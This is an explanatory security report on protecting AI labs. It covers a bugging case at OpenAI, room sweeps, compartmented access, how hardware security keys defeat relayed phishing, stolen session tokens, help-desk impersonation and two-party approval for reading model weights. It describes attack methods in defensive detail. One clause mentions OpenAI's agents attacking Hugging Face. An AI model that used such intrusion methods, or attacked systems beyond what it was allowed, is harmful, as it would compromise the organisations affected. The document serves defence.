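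His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the charge concerns recording, not acting as a foreign agent. The defence has since described him as an over-curious tinkerer without worse intentions, and another of his lawyers, David Rizk, said after the bail hearing that most or all of the government's concerns would prove illusory. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a later one. Because the charge covers only secret recording, a conviction would not establish whether he made the recordings for someone else, or for whom.

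### Which controls failed and which worked

If the prosecutors' account is accurate, the first failure was in controlling access to the room. Only executives and their assistants could book it, but a booking rule doesn't stop anyone from walking into an empty room. The visitor log didn't help either, because the person involved was an employee.

The usual computer controls would not have helped much either. Companies often configure USB ports to block data from unknown devices, but this recorder only needed the port for electricity. Network monitoring also can't detect a recorder that writes to a memory card, because such a recorder sends nothing over the network.

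The internal productivity tool is a harder case, because where executives meet is not much of a secret and a new employee might have good reasons to ask. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access can show people information they aren't authorised to see. Even if Alfozan could have looked up every answer himself, the tool would have spared him from asking a colleague, who might have wondered why he wanted to know.

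Somebody found the device by looking behind the television, in what Antena 3 described as a routine check about two days after the installation. The corridor cameras helped narrow the search, and the extra camera produced better evidence than either the check or the corridor footage. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan only on the day of his arrest, so he had no obvious reason to stay away from the room in the meantime. A company that announces such a find on the first day will probably never learn who would have come back to check on the device.

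Still, two days understates how long the company took to notice. If the recordings do run through September, someone had been recording meetings for weeks before anyone found a device.

### Securing the room

The simplest improvement is to give sensitive rooms their own badge readers and admit only authorised staff, even between meetings. The door records then also show who entered when no meeting was taking place. A camera outside the room, facing the entrance, is usually better than one inside, since footage of the meeting would itself be worth stealing.

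Searching a room for hidden devices, or sweeping it, takes several methods because each one misses something. A radio scan detects a microphone that is transmitting over Wi-Fi but not a recorder that stores its audio. A non-linear junction detector can find electronics that are switched off by sending out a radio signal and picking up the distorted echo that semiconductors return. But it also reacts to ordinary electronics such as a television, so it can miss a device hidden in the back of one. The third method is visual inspection, ideally using a photograph of how the cables and ports should look. This takes a few minutes and no special training, so an assistant can do it before every important meeting.

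If a lab sweeps a room every 30 days, a recorder planted on a random day will run for 15 days on average before the next sweep. With weekly sweeps, the average falls to three and a half days. An insider may well know the schedule and remove the device the evening before a sweep, so some sweeps should come at irregular times.

A lab can also make recorders harder to hide or power in meeting rooms by fitting locking plugs in spare USB ports, mounting screens with the sockets behind a cover and removing unused gadgets. These measures don't stop someone from sticking a battery-powered recorder under the table, but someone has to come back to change the battery when it runs out.

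Sweeps for listening devices don't protect against a participant who leaves a phone recording. Banning phones from the most sensitive meetings deals with this, though it is inconvenient. For most other meetings, a lab has to rely on inviting only the people who need to be there.

Labs need a rule about who wipes whiteboards, because everyone in a meeting assumes somebody else will. The person who booked the room is the obvious choice. Copies can remain after the board is wiped, since participants' photographs may go straight to a personal cloud account and electronic whiteboards often save what was written.

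A privacy filter on a laptop narrows the angle from which someone can read the screen. It blocks the view from the next seat but not from directly behind the user, so people should sit with their backs to a wall when they can. In an office, blinds or frosted film will stop someone with a telephoto lens from reading a whiteboard. Sound is harder to contain because speech makes window glass vibrate slightly, and an eavesdropper can pick up the vibration by bouncing a laser off the pane. RAND's ISL4 therefore includes devices that add noise to windows, though few labs below that level would need them.

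Conversations outside the office are the hardest to control because no device can control them. Someone practising elicitation rarely asks a direct question. At a conference, they might confidently make a false claim about how a lab trains its models and wait for a researcher to correct it. A workable rule is that staff don't discuss unreleased work on trains or in restaurants or shared workspaces, and don't confirm or deny a stranger's guesses. Staff also need to be able to report a slip without fearing for their jobs, or the lab will hear only about slips that someone else noticed.

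### Need-to-know access and its cost

Rules about what people may discuss are easier to follow when fewer people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 86 percent if 2,000 people know (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰), and about 5 percent if 50 people know.

OpenAI calls its version of this practice "information tenting". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had sharply reduced the number of staff who could learn about new algorithms. While OpenAI was developing o1, code-named Strawberry, people on the project had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

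Tenting a project, which means limiting knowledge of it to a named group of employees, makes it normal to refuse a colleague's questions about it. This takes some pressure off the person who is asked, because in an open company colleagues expect an answer and refusing looks rude. Tenting also gives investigators a short list of names if the secret gets out.

Restricting access to information can make research harder. One person told the Financial Times that staff had "everything or nothing", which made work difficult for some teams. Engineers without access may spend weeks on a problem that a colleague has already solved, while those with access may learn far more than their jobs require. Such broad access also weakens security, because bribing or stealing from one person who has it could expose everything. The same person said the company later became better at giving people access to only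 the parts they needed.

RAND's levels follow a similar progression. ISL2 requires only an informal habit of sharing sensitive work with the teams that need it. At ISL3, each compartment has a written list of members, a code name, its own non-disclosure agreement and monitoring of what passes between compartments. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider particularly difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts largely agreed that strict separation protects secrets and slows work down, but they disagreed about when the protection justifies the delay.

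Most labs would probably do best to start with a few restricted projects, each with a small membership, a named person who approves new members, and an end date. Without end dates, these projects accumulate and staff stop taking the restrictions seriously.

### Internal chat and documents

Chat systems undo much of this work if every employee can search every conversation. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

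OpenAI's executives told the board about the breach, and told staff at a company meeting in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the newspaper, this was because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and because the executives believed the person was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first reason makes sense for a breach of customer data, where the people affected need to know. It has little bearing on the loss of technical discussions, where the harm depends on who ends up reading them, and the company could not be sure who that would be.

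An internal discussion forum is attractive to a thief because employees have already picked out the important material. They explain new methods in plain language, link to the relevant documents and name the person to ask. A lab can limit the damage by keeping sensitive projects in closed channels, reviewing their membership when people change teams, and deleting old messages on a schedule. New staff learn a great deal from old discussions, but moving the lasting conclusions into a document with its own access list keeps most of that benefit.

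Documents allow finer control than chat. Under RAND's ISL3, each document has a sensitivity label, which software can use to block printing or attaching the document to an outside email. Watermarks with the reader's name discourage people from photographing the screen, but they don't prevent anyone from retyping the text. To help trace retyped text, RAND's ISL4 adds the canary trap, in which each recipient gets a slightly different version. With ten places where the wording can take one of two forms, a lab can make 1,024 distinct copies (2¹⁰), and a leaked paragraph that contains enough of those places will point to one recipient. That recipient may not be the leaker, because someone else may have copied the document from their laptop.

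Internal AI assistants make old mistakes in access settings easier to exploit. A design document that everyone in the company can technically open may be safe for years because nobody knows it is there, until an assistant finds it in answer to a vague question. The assistant should search only documents the user is already allowed to open, and the lab should correct overly broad permissions before connecting it. The lab should also restrict calendar details, since most colleagues need to see only that an executive is busy from two to three, not the room, the subject or the guests' names.

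## How hardware security keys stop phishing

Restricting a document to 50 people does little good if an attacker can log in as one of them. Attackers usually do this by phishing, which here means luring an employee to a fake login page. A hardware security key, which the employee plugs into a USB port or holds against a phone, stops this attack even when the employee believes the page is real.

### Public-key signatures

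A user has to send a password to the site, so anyone who can pose as the site can collect it. A security key uses a pair of numbers instead. The private key stays in the device and produces signatures. The site stores the public key, which can only check signatures.

For example, suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the device raises it to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. To check the signature, the site raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If somebody changes the message to 5, the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers hundreds of digits long on today's computers.

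This is RSA, one of several signature methods that websites can accept. Most security keys use elliptic curves, which need shorter numbers, but the public and private keys have the same roles. A thief who copies the site's database gets only public keys, which are useless for logging in.

### Registration

Security keys use a protocol called FIDO2. One part covers communication between the computer and the key. The other part, WebAuthn, covers browsers and websites. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) released the current version of WebAuthn, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August.

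Staff at Tallow, an invented lab, log in at login.tallowlab.example. On an engineer's first day, someone from IT checks their identity and opens the registration page with them. The site sends a random number, called the challenge, and the domain the key will be registered for. The browser checks that the page may claim this domain. A page at login.tallowlab.example can claim its own full address or tallowlab.example, but not another company's domain or everything ending in .example.

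The engineer then touches the security key, which generates a new key pair for this domain. It sends back the public key and an identifier, and the site stores both with the engineer's account. The security key generates a different pair for every site, so two sites can't tell from comparing their records that they share a user.

Some devices don't have room for many private keys. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues), Google's account of the design that preceded FIDO2, describes a solution. The device encrypts each private key with a secret that never leaves it, and the site stores the encrypted key as part of the identifier. At each login the site sends the identifier back, and only that device can decrypt the key.

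### Login, step by step

1. The engineer opens the login page, and the site sends a new challenge. In W3C's sample code this is 32 random bytes, so in practice no challenge ever repeats.
2. The browser writes a short record, the client data, which contains the challenge and the web address of the page. The page can't change this address because the browser fills it in.
3. The browser computes a SHA-256 hash of the client data, which is a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if even one letter of the record changes. It sends the hash and the domain to the security key.
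4. The device looks for a private key that it created for this domain. If it has none, the login stops here.
5. The engineer touches the device and, if the site requires it, enters a PIN.
6. The device writes a record of its own, the authenticator data, adds the hash from step 3 to the end and signs the result.
7. The site checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge and address are the right ones. If everything matches, the engineer is in.

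The developer reference *AuthenticatorAssertionResponse* gives the same two ingredients for the signature. With ‖ meaning "followed by", the device computes:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

Each item under the signature lets the site detect a different problem.

| Signed item | Where it comes from | What the site can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The site, through the client data | Someone replaying an old login |
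| Web address | The browser, through the client data | A login that began on another site |
| Hash of the domain | The authenticator data | A signature for another domain |
| Flags for touch and PIN | The authenticator data | A login without the required touch or PIN |
| Counter | The authenticator data | A possible copy of the device |

### One relay attack against five login methods

Suppose a criminal group registers tallowlab-login.example and puts a copy of Tallow's login page there. It gets a valid certificate for the domain, so the browser shows no warning. Then it texts Tallow's engineers a link to the page, saying their on-call schedule has changed. When an engineer types something into the page, a program enters it on the real site within a second or two.

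| Login method | What the engineer does | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | Types it into the fake page | Logs in, and can do so again until the password changes |
| Password and texted code | Receives a real code, because the group's login attempt triggered one, and types it in | Enters the code before it expires |
| Password and app code | Types in six digits that the phone computes from a stored secret and the time | Enters the digits, usually within 30 seconds |
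| Password and push prompt | Taps "Yes" on the phone, believing the prompt belongs to their own login | Waits for the real site to let it in |

The codes are genuine and current, but they are the same whichever site the engineer types them into. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) therefore distinguish replay resistance from phishing resistance. A one-time code is replay-resistant because a recorded login can't be reused later, but it is not phishing-resistant, since an impostor can pass it on while it is still valid.

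When the engineer uses a security key, the group's program starts a login at the real site and receives a genuine challenge. The fake page then has to get the engineer's device to sign the challenge so that the group can relay the signature, but neither request it could make produces one. If the page requests a signature for tallowlab.example, the browser returns an error because the page's address is outside that domain. If it requests one for tallowlab-login.example, the browser passes the request on, but the login stops at step 4 because the device has no private key for that domain.

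The group could first persuade the engineer to register the security key with the fake site. The device would create a new key pair and sign the challenge with the new private key. The real site would reject the signature because it doesn't match the public key on file and covers the fake site's web address, so the group still couldn't log in. The group may have the engineer's password, though, so the engineer needs to tell the lab about the text message.

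This protection relies on the browser reporting the true address. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) tampered with a browser to test the protection. They added their own certificate authority to the list the browser trusts, so that it accepted an imitation of the target site as the real one, and they intercepted the user's traffic. They concluded that successful attacks take substantial effort and that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds. An attacker generally must already control the laptop to change the browser's trusted list, and could then do something simpler, such as copying the session token after login.

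NIST recognises a stronger method, channel binding, in which the signature also covers an identifier of the encrypted connection. An impostor with a certificate for the real address would still have one connection to the user and another to the real site, so the signed identifier would not match the real site's connection. US government smart cards work this way. WebAuthn meets NIST's definition of phishing resistance by tying the login to the site's name instead.

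### Touches and PINs

A touch confirms that someone is present, which stops malware from using a plugged-in key while its owner is away. A thief could also touch a stolen key, but requiring a PIN or fingerprint guards against this. The key checks either one internally and sends the site only a flag showing that the check succeeded, so the PIN cannot be intercepted on the network. If the key locks after eight wrong attempts, a thief has an 8 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN.

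Even then, the flag shows only that somebody passed the device's check. W3C notes that several people may know the same PIN or have fingerprints registered on the same device. NIST similarly says that its whole scheme protects against the theft of credentials but not against employees who share them willingly.

Most security keys have no screen, so an engineer can't see which request a touch will approve. Malware that controls the laptop may also be able to swap one request for another and wait for the engineer to touch the key.

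### Device-bound keys and synced passkeys

A passkey is a WebAuthn credential that lets people log in without first typing a username. A security key, phone, laptop or password manager can store it. A device-bound passkey stays in the device that created it. Software copies a synced passkey's private key to the user's other devices, usually through a cloud account.

Both kinds stop the relay attack on Tallow, because the browser handles the address in the same way. They differ in how else an attacker might get the private key. If an engineer keeps a synced passkey in a personal cloud account, someone who takes over that account may be able to add a phone to it and receive the passkey. The lab's login is then only as safe as an account the lab doesn't manage. But synced passkeys are much more convenient, and an engineer who loses a phone still has the passkey on a laptop.

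A site can tell whether a passkey can be backed up. Under the W3C standard, the device or software that creates a passkey sets this permanently at creation and reports it in the authenticator data. A lab can therefore refuse any passkey that allows backups.

A dishonest program could report that a passkey is bound to a device when the program can in fact copy it. Attestation guards against this. The manufacturer builds a second private key into the device, and at registration the device uses that key to sign the new public key. The lab can then check that the signature comes from a model it has approved. Lang and colleagues recommended giving a whole batch of devices the same attestation key so that sites can't track individual users. A shared key also lets a site reject the entire batch if the manufacturer discovers a flaw.

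### NIST's assurance levels

The NIST guidelines sort logins into three authentication assurance levels (AALs), mainly for US federal agencies. Their main requirements are below.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One is enough | Two | Two, one of them a cryptographic key |
| Phishing resistance | Optional | The site must offer it | Required |
| Private keys that software can copy | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
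| Time before a new login | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity | 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity |

A factor is something the user knows, has or is, such as a password, a device or a fingerprint. Synced passkeys can't reach AAL3, because syncing requires a private key that software can export. A security key with a PIN can reach AAL3, and so can a simpler key used with a password, if the device meets NIST's hardware requirements.

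AAL2 requires a company to offer a phishing-resistant login but not to make anyone use it, so every employee could still log in with a password and an app code. NIST does require federal agencies to make staff and contractors use phishing-resistant logins. For a lab, AAL3 is a sensible minimum for anyone who can read model weights, change access rights or approve code for release. Synced passkeys are probably good enough for most other staff, and far better than codes.

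### How well the keys work

The best-known evidence comes from Google, which first gave security keys to its own staff. Lang and colleagues studied a deployment to more than 50,000 employees who had previously used one-time codes, mostly from a USB device that typed them in. Over a two-day period, 3 percent of logins with codes failed, compared with none with security keys. Logging in with keys was also noticeably faster. Support incidents per employee rose slightly during the rollout and then fell, and codes caused more of them than keys at every stage. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year.

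These figures measure convenience and cost. They come from people who logged in on those two days, so they overrepresent frequent users, who have had more practice. Lang and colleagues said the security benefit was hard to quantify because it consists of attacks that did not succeed.

In July 2018 a Google spokesperson told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the company introduced security keys. Google had more than 85,000 employees and had required them all to use the keys since early 2017. This is an impressive record for such an obvious target, but the statement includes no comparison group or count of phishing attempts, and Google may have improved other defences in the same period. "Reported or confirmed" also excludes any takeover that nobody noticed.

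*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) is the main source for comparing methods. Researchers from Google and New York University studied attempts to break into ordinary Google accounts between February and May 2018. When Google's software flagged a login as suspicious, it required extra proof, and the researchers counted how often this kept the attacker out. Their data covered 300,000 cases involving bots, 50,867 involving phishers and 453 involving targeted attacks on 214 accounts.

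| Extra proof | Bots blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Texted code | 100% | 96% | 76% |

Login checks that ask for information such as the user's secondary email address stopped as few as 10 percent of phishing attacks, since a fake page can ask for the same information.

The last column matters most to a lab. If one targeted attack in ten gets past a phone prompt, a group that has stolen 30 engineers' passwords can expect to get into about three accounts. This column is also the least certain, because the 453 cases were spread over several kinds of proof. Google's software picked the strongest proof each account supported rather than assigning one at random, so people who received prompts may have differed in other ways from people who received texts. The rates also reflect what attackers tried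 in 2018. A texted code works well against phishers who collect passwords and use them days later, but badly against a program that relays the code at once.

Google's *New research* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. Google doesn't say how many such users there were. If there were only a few, they might all have escaped phishing even without the keys, particularly as Google estimated that only one user in a million faces attackers of this kind. These attackers were criminal groups that charged around $750 to break into an account and might keep trying for more than a month, whereas a lab's staff can expect attackers with larger budgets.

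*Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) reports on 1,200 people who used passkeys for 12 weeks. They logged in on the first attempt 98 percent of the time, the same rate as with passwords. Help-desk tickets fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users a week, and there were no observed account takeovers.

Other companies will probably see a smaller fall in help desk tickets. At the earlier rate, the average user contacted the help desk about every eight weeks, which suggests unusually troublesome passwords. The absence of account takeovers is also weak evidence. By a standard rule of thumb, no cases among 1,200 people over 12 weeks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 400 over that period. At that upper limit, a company of 5,000 would have 12 or 13 takeovers every 12 weeks.

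None of these studies compared security keys with another method in a randomised trial. The best reason to trust the keys is still the protocol, because anyone can trace a relay attack through it and see where the attack fails. The deployments show that tens of thousands of people can use the keys every day without much trouble, which isn't evident from the protocol alone.

### OpenAI's rule for users of its cyber models

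AI labs have begun to require this kind of login from some of their customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that also covers Codex, the company's coding tool. The setting disables passwords, so users have to log in with a passkey or a physical security key. It also shortens sessions, sends an alert at each login and turns off account recovery by email or text message. Users recover their accounts with backup passkeys, security keys or recovery keys, and OpenAI's support staff can't help users who lose all of these.

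Since 1 June 2026, the setting has been compulsory for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who use the programme's most capable and permissive models. The programme gives people who defend computer systems access to models that are more capable in cybersecurity and refuse less. The setting is required because an attacker who stole one of these accounts would gain a model that helps with tasks the public version refuses.

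The rule doesn't require hardware. OpenAI sells members discounted YubiKeys, a common brand of security key, but it also accepts software passkeys. These stop phishing too, but they leave the risk that someone takes over the cloud account that syncs a passkey. Organisations in the programme can instead attest that their own single sign-on uses phishing-resistant authentication. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether it checks this. The rule applies to customers, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI's own employees log in.

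### Lost, tampered and flawed keys

Employees sometimes lose keys, so it helps to give each person two. Suppose each key has a 3 percent chance of going missing in a year. A lab that gives two keys to each of 1,000 employees will lose about 60 keys a year, but only about one person will lose both (0.03² × 1,000 = 0.9), provided people don't keep them in the same bag. Google issued one key per computer, or about two per employee. KrebsOnSecurity put the price of a basic model at $20 in 2018. At that price, two keys each for 1,000 people would cost $40,000, which is little for a company that spends tens of millions on training a model.

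A spare key improves security as well as convenience. An employee who loses their only key has to ask the help desk to restore access, and attackers can imitate that request. NIST also requires a way to cancel a key as soon as its owner reports it missing, and until then only the PIN protects it.

A key that was compromised before the lab received it is more worrying. In their second experiment, Berladskyy and Aßmuth corrupted an authenticator so that it generated cryptographic keys the attacker already knew. A site would accept signatures from such a device because they are valid. Labs should therefore buy from the manufacturer or an authorised dealer and never second-hand. Checking attestation at registration will catch most counterfeits, which lack the manufacturer's attestation key. It won't catch a genuine device that someone altered without disturbing that key, or one made in a compromised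 factory.

Labs also need to consider how to deliver keys to remote staff. In one of W3C's examples, an employer mails a key that it has already set up and sends a temporary PIN by another route, so that a thief who intercepts the parcel can't use the key.

Genuine devices can also have design flaws. Researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to a device works out its private key by measuring variations in its timing, power use or radio emissions. These attacks usually require expensive equipment, expertise and time alone with the device, so they don't suit a criminal who wants many accounts, but a state that wants one engineer's account might consider them worthwhile. NIST advises that hardware for AAL3 should resist such measurements. According to Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?*, Google still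 regarded physical keys as the strongest protection against phishing despite bugs in some of them.

The counter can reveal a copied key. Suppose an attacker copies an engineer's key when its counter stands at 412 and logs in with the copy, which sends 413. When the engineer next logs in, the original also sends 413. The number should rise with every login, so the repeat indicates a problem, but it doesn't show which device is the copy. The warning comes only after the attacker has logged in, and it helps only if the site checks the counter and somebody acts on the result.

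Many security keys don't accept software updates, which protects them from malicious updates but means a lab has to replace flawed ones. The lab should keep a list of which employee has which model, so that it doesn't spend the first week after a flaw is announced working out whose keys to replace.

### Weaker methods left switched on

The most common weakness is a backup login method that doesn't require the key. If Tallow's login page lets people who have forgotten their key use a texted code instead, the criminal group only has to change its fake page to show a message that the security key isn't responding, with a box for entering a code. The engineer enters the code, and the relay works just as it did before Tallow bought the keys.

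This is why it matters that Google's finding was about users who relied exclusively on security keys, and why OpenAI's setting turns passwords off. In the system that Doerfler and colleagues studied, someone who failed one challenge could not then choose a weaker type. This strictness can lock out legitimate users, and a lab that doesn't hand out spare keys when it removes its fallbacks will soon face pressure to bring them back.

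Old exceptions to a security key requirement are harder to find than a link on the login page. A lab may require security keys for email but have a file server that still accepts passwords, or 40 contractors who never received keys. Programs and AI agents can't touch a device, so they log in with other credentials that an attacker may be able to copy. A simple check is to count a month's successful logins by method. If 49,600 out of 50,000 used a security key, the lab should investigate the other 400, starting with accounts that can reach the model weights.

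## Access after login: sessions, account recovery and approvals

A security key proves who is logging in. So that the user doesn't have to touch the key again for every page, the site gives the browser a session token, usually a long random string, which the browser sends back with each later request. The site looks up the string, finds the user's account and responds. If a thief sends the same string from another computer, the site will respond in the same way, without asking for a password, PIN or key.

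### Stolen tokens

Malware on a laptop can copy session tokens from the browser's files. If the site still accepts texted codes or push prompts, a fake login page can also steal a token by relaying the user's login to the real site and copying the token the site sends back. A thief can also break into a server that holds many users' tokens.

The simplest defence is to make tokens expire. NIST's highest assurance level limits sessions to 12 hours, so a thief who copies a token at a random point in a session of that length has six hours left on average. In a 30-day session, the average is 15 days. NIST's 15-minute inactivity limit protects a laptop left open in a café, but a thief's program can keep a stolen session alive by sending a request every ten minutes. Very short sessions are also risky, because people who log in 20 times a day start touching their security keys without looking at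 what they are approving.

A lab can also bind the token to one device. At login, the laptop creates a key pair and keeps the private key in a security chip, and the site stores the public key with the session. The site periodically sends a challenge that the laptop has to sign. A stolen token stops working on the thief's computer at the next challenge. Both the browser and the site have to support this, so older internal tools often lack it.

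Many companies used to trust any request from inside the office network. Under the approach known as zero trust, a request gains no trust from its location, and the system decides each time whether this person, on this device, may open this resource. The device identifies itself with a certificate that the lab installed, and software on it reports whether the disk is encrypted and the operating system is up to date. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic said it would restrict the access of devices that fall behind on critical updates until someone installs them. A rule like this would keep out an unpatched home computer like the one in the LastPass breach. But the report comes from the device itself, so malware with enough control of a laptop can falsify it.

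Finally, a site can require users to touch their security key again before sensitive actions, such as registering another key, changing access rights or connecting an outside service to the code. Someone with only a stolen session token could still read whatever the session allows, but could not use the token to gain permanent access.

| Defence | Thief using a copied token elsewhere | Malware working through the engineer's laptop |
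|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Loses access when the token expires | Copies the next token too |
| Token bound to the device | Fails at the next challenge | Succeeds |
| Device check | Fails without the device's certificate | Succeeds unless the check detects the malware |
| Fresh key touch | Can read, but can't take sensitive actions | Has to trick the engineer into touching the key |

Malware on the engineer's own laptop is a much harder problem, because its requests come from the right device with the right token. The lab has to keep it from running at all. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its machines, but in its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 standard it claims only that this restriction and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware".

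A lab also needs to be able to end sessions early. Disabling an account stops new logins but may leave existing sessions open, so a dismissed employee could keep reading email on a phone for hours. The problem is worse in systems that use tokens signed by the site and containing the user's name and an expiry time. A server can check such a token quickly because it doesn't need to look anything up, but it will keep accepting the token until it expires unless it also checks a list of cancelled tokens.

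### The Hacktron case

In July 2026, three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI used stolen tokens to get from a public forum into OpenAI's internal code, as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob recount in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). They had been looking for flaws at several AI companies. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they found one in how the software behind OpenAI's community forum handled images, and on 25 July they used it to take over the forum's server.

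Members could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, so the server gave the researchers access to members' tokens. To the researchers' surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal report. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, one of whom had connected Codex to the company's private code on the hosting service GitHub. The researchers used that employee's account to have Codex propose a harmless change to a documentation file, as proof, and then stopped. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the change. The work took less than 72 hours from the first discovery.

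Security keys on the employees' accounts would not have prevented this, and the researchers didn't need anyone to click on anything.

OpenAI responded by narrowing the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoking the affected tokens and sessions. The revocation ended this intrusion, but the narrower permissions matter more for future ones. A token should specify the service it is for, and every other service should refuse it. If OpenAI's systems had enforced that rule, an intruder who took over the forum would have gained access only to the forum.

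It is slightly unclear how much the researchers saw. They say they avoided learning anything sensitive, while OpenAI told the newspaper that its review found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata from private repositories. Both can be true, since proposing a change involves reading something about the repository. Their potential access is more worrying, because people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the newspaper that the repository holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not model weights. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, OpenAI said that the repository contains neither the weights nor all of the company's code, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could still see the details of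 many projects unrelated to their own work.

OpenAI responded quickly, confirming its fix about 14 hours after the researchers' first report, but a criminal would not have reported the flaw. rootxharsh and colleagues received a $6,500 reward. OpenAI said its reward programme excluded testing of the forum, so the payment covered only the flaw on OpenAI's own side. Companies often exclude systems that another firm hosts, but this one held tokens that gave access to employees' accounts. When a lab decides what outsiders may test, it should consider what a system's tokens give access to as well as what the system stores.

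After this case and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face earlier that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers onto defence. He said they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues", but did not list them.

### Account recovery

An attacker who can't steal a token can try to persuade the lab to give them a new login. The attacker phones the IT help desk, gives an engineer's name, says their phone and security key were in a stolen bag and asks to register a new key. If the help desk agrees, the attacker has a valid key to the engineer's account, and defences against phishing won't stop them from logging in.

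The cleaning-products company Clorox described a case of this kind in a July 2025 lawsuit against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Clorox alleged that in August 2023 Cognizant's agents reset an employee's password and multi-factor login at a caller's request without checking who was calling, so the caller needed no technical skill to get the resets. Clorox put its losses from the resulting attack at about $380 million. Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service and not to manage its cybersecurity.

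Checking the caller's date of birth or employee number would be only a little better, because an attacker can find both in old data leaks. Recognising the voice is not safe either now that software can imitate one from a short recording. A procedure that would have stopped the call has the help desk do the following:

1. End the call and phone the employee back on the number in the company directory.
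2. Ask the employee's manager, also through the directory, to confirm the loss after speaking to the employee on video or in person.
3. Cancel the old keys and end all open sessions.
4. Hand over the new key at a company office, against photo identification. A remote employee can show it to a colleague or a notary.
5. Notify the employee at every address on file, and block access to sensitive systems for a day in case the real employee objects.

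The callback alone stops most impostors. It fails if the attacker has taken over the employee's phone number or if the employee's phone really was in the stolen bag, so the procedure also involves the manager and an office visit.

This is slow, but a lab that issues everyone two keys will rarely need it. Far more often, people leave a key at home, and reception can simply lend them one that expires that evening, provided it checks their photo.

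Help-desk agents are likely to break the procedure when a caller sounds senior, angry and rushed. The lab can prevent this by making the reset button work only after the manager has approved the reset with a security key. For accounts that can reach model weights or change access rights, ordinary help-desk agents should have no reset button.

### A request to read model weights

Tokens and recovery procedures will sometimes fail, so a valid session alone should not give access to the weights. In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have permanent access to the systems that matter most. Instead, staff ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Large technology companies already worked this way, and Anthropic argued that even new labs without their resources could do so.

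By May 2025 Anthropic was using an automated version, which it calls two-party control, to protect its own weights. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic doesn't publish how long access lasts, who may approve it or how many requests it receives, so the example below fills in those details for Tallow, the invented lab.

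A Tallow engineer suspects that part of a model's weights file became corrupted when it was copied between two clusters.

1. The engineer opens a request, names the file, asks for two hours of read access and links to the report of the fault.
2. The approval system asks for a touch of the security key. A stolen session token isn't enough to submit the request.
3. The system picks an approver from a list of colleagues who know this work. The approver reads the fault report, messages the engineer to ask why comparing checksums (short fingerprints of the file) won't settle the matter, and accepts the answer.
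4. The approver touches a security key too.
5. The system issues a credential that can read this one file, from one machine inside the cluster, for two hours.
6. It writes a log entry with both names, the reason, the file, the times and every read, in storage that neither of them can alter.
7. After two hours the credential expires and the system closes any open connection. If it didn't, a copy that began a minute before the deadline could run on all night.

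Expiring permissions reduce the time in which a stolen account could open the weights. If 20 people have permanent access, their accounts can open the weights for a combined 175,200 hours a year (20 × 8,760). If each person instead uses two-hour permissions twice a month, the total falls to 960 hours, about half a percent of that. Anthropic also says that time limits leave its security team with less to monitor. Any read of the weights without an open request is then enough reason to raise an alarm.

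Removing the need for an access request is better than reviewing one. Anthropic also planned to give researchers tools for working with models without direct access to the weights. At Tallow, the engineer would not have needed to request access if a program had compared the two copies and reported only where they differed.

### How approvals fail

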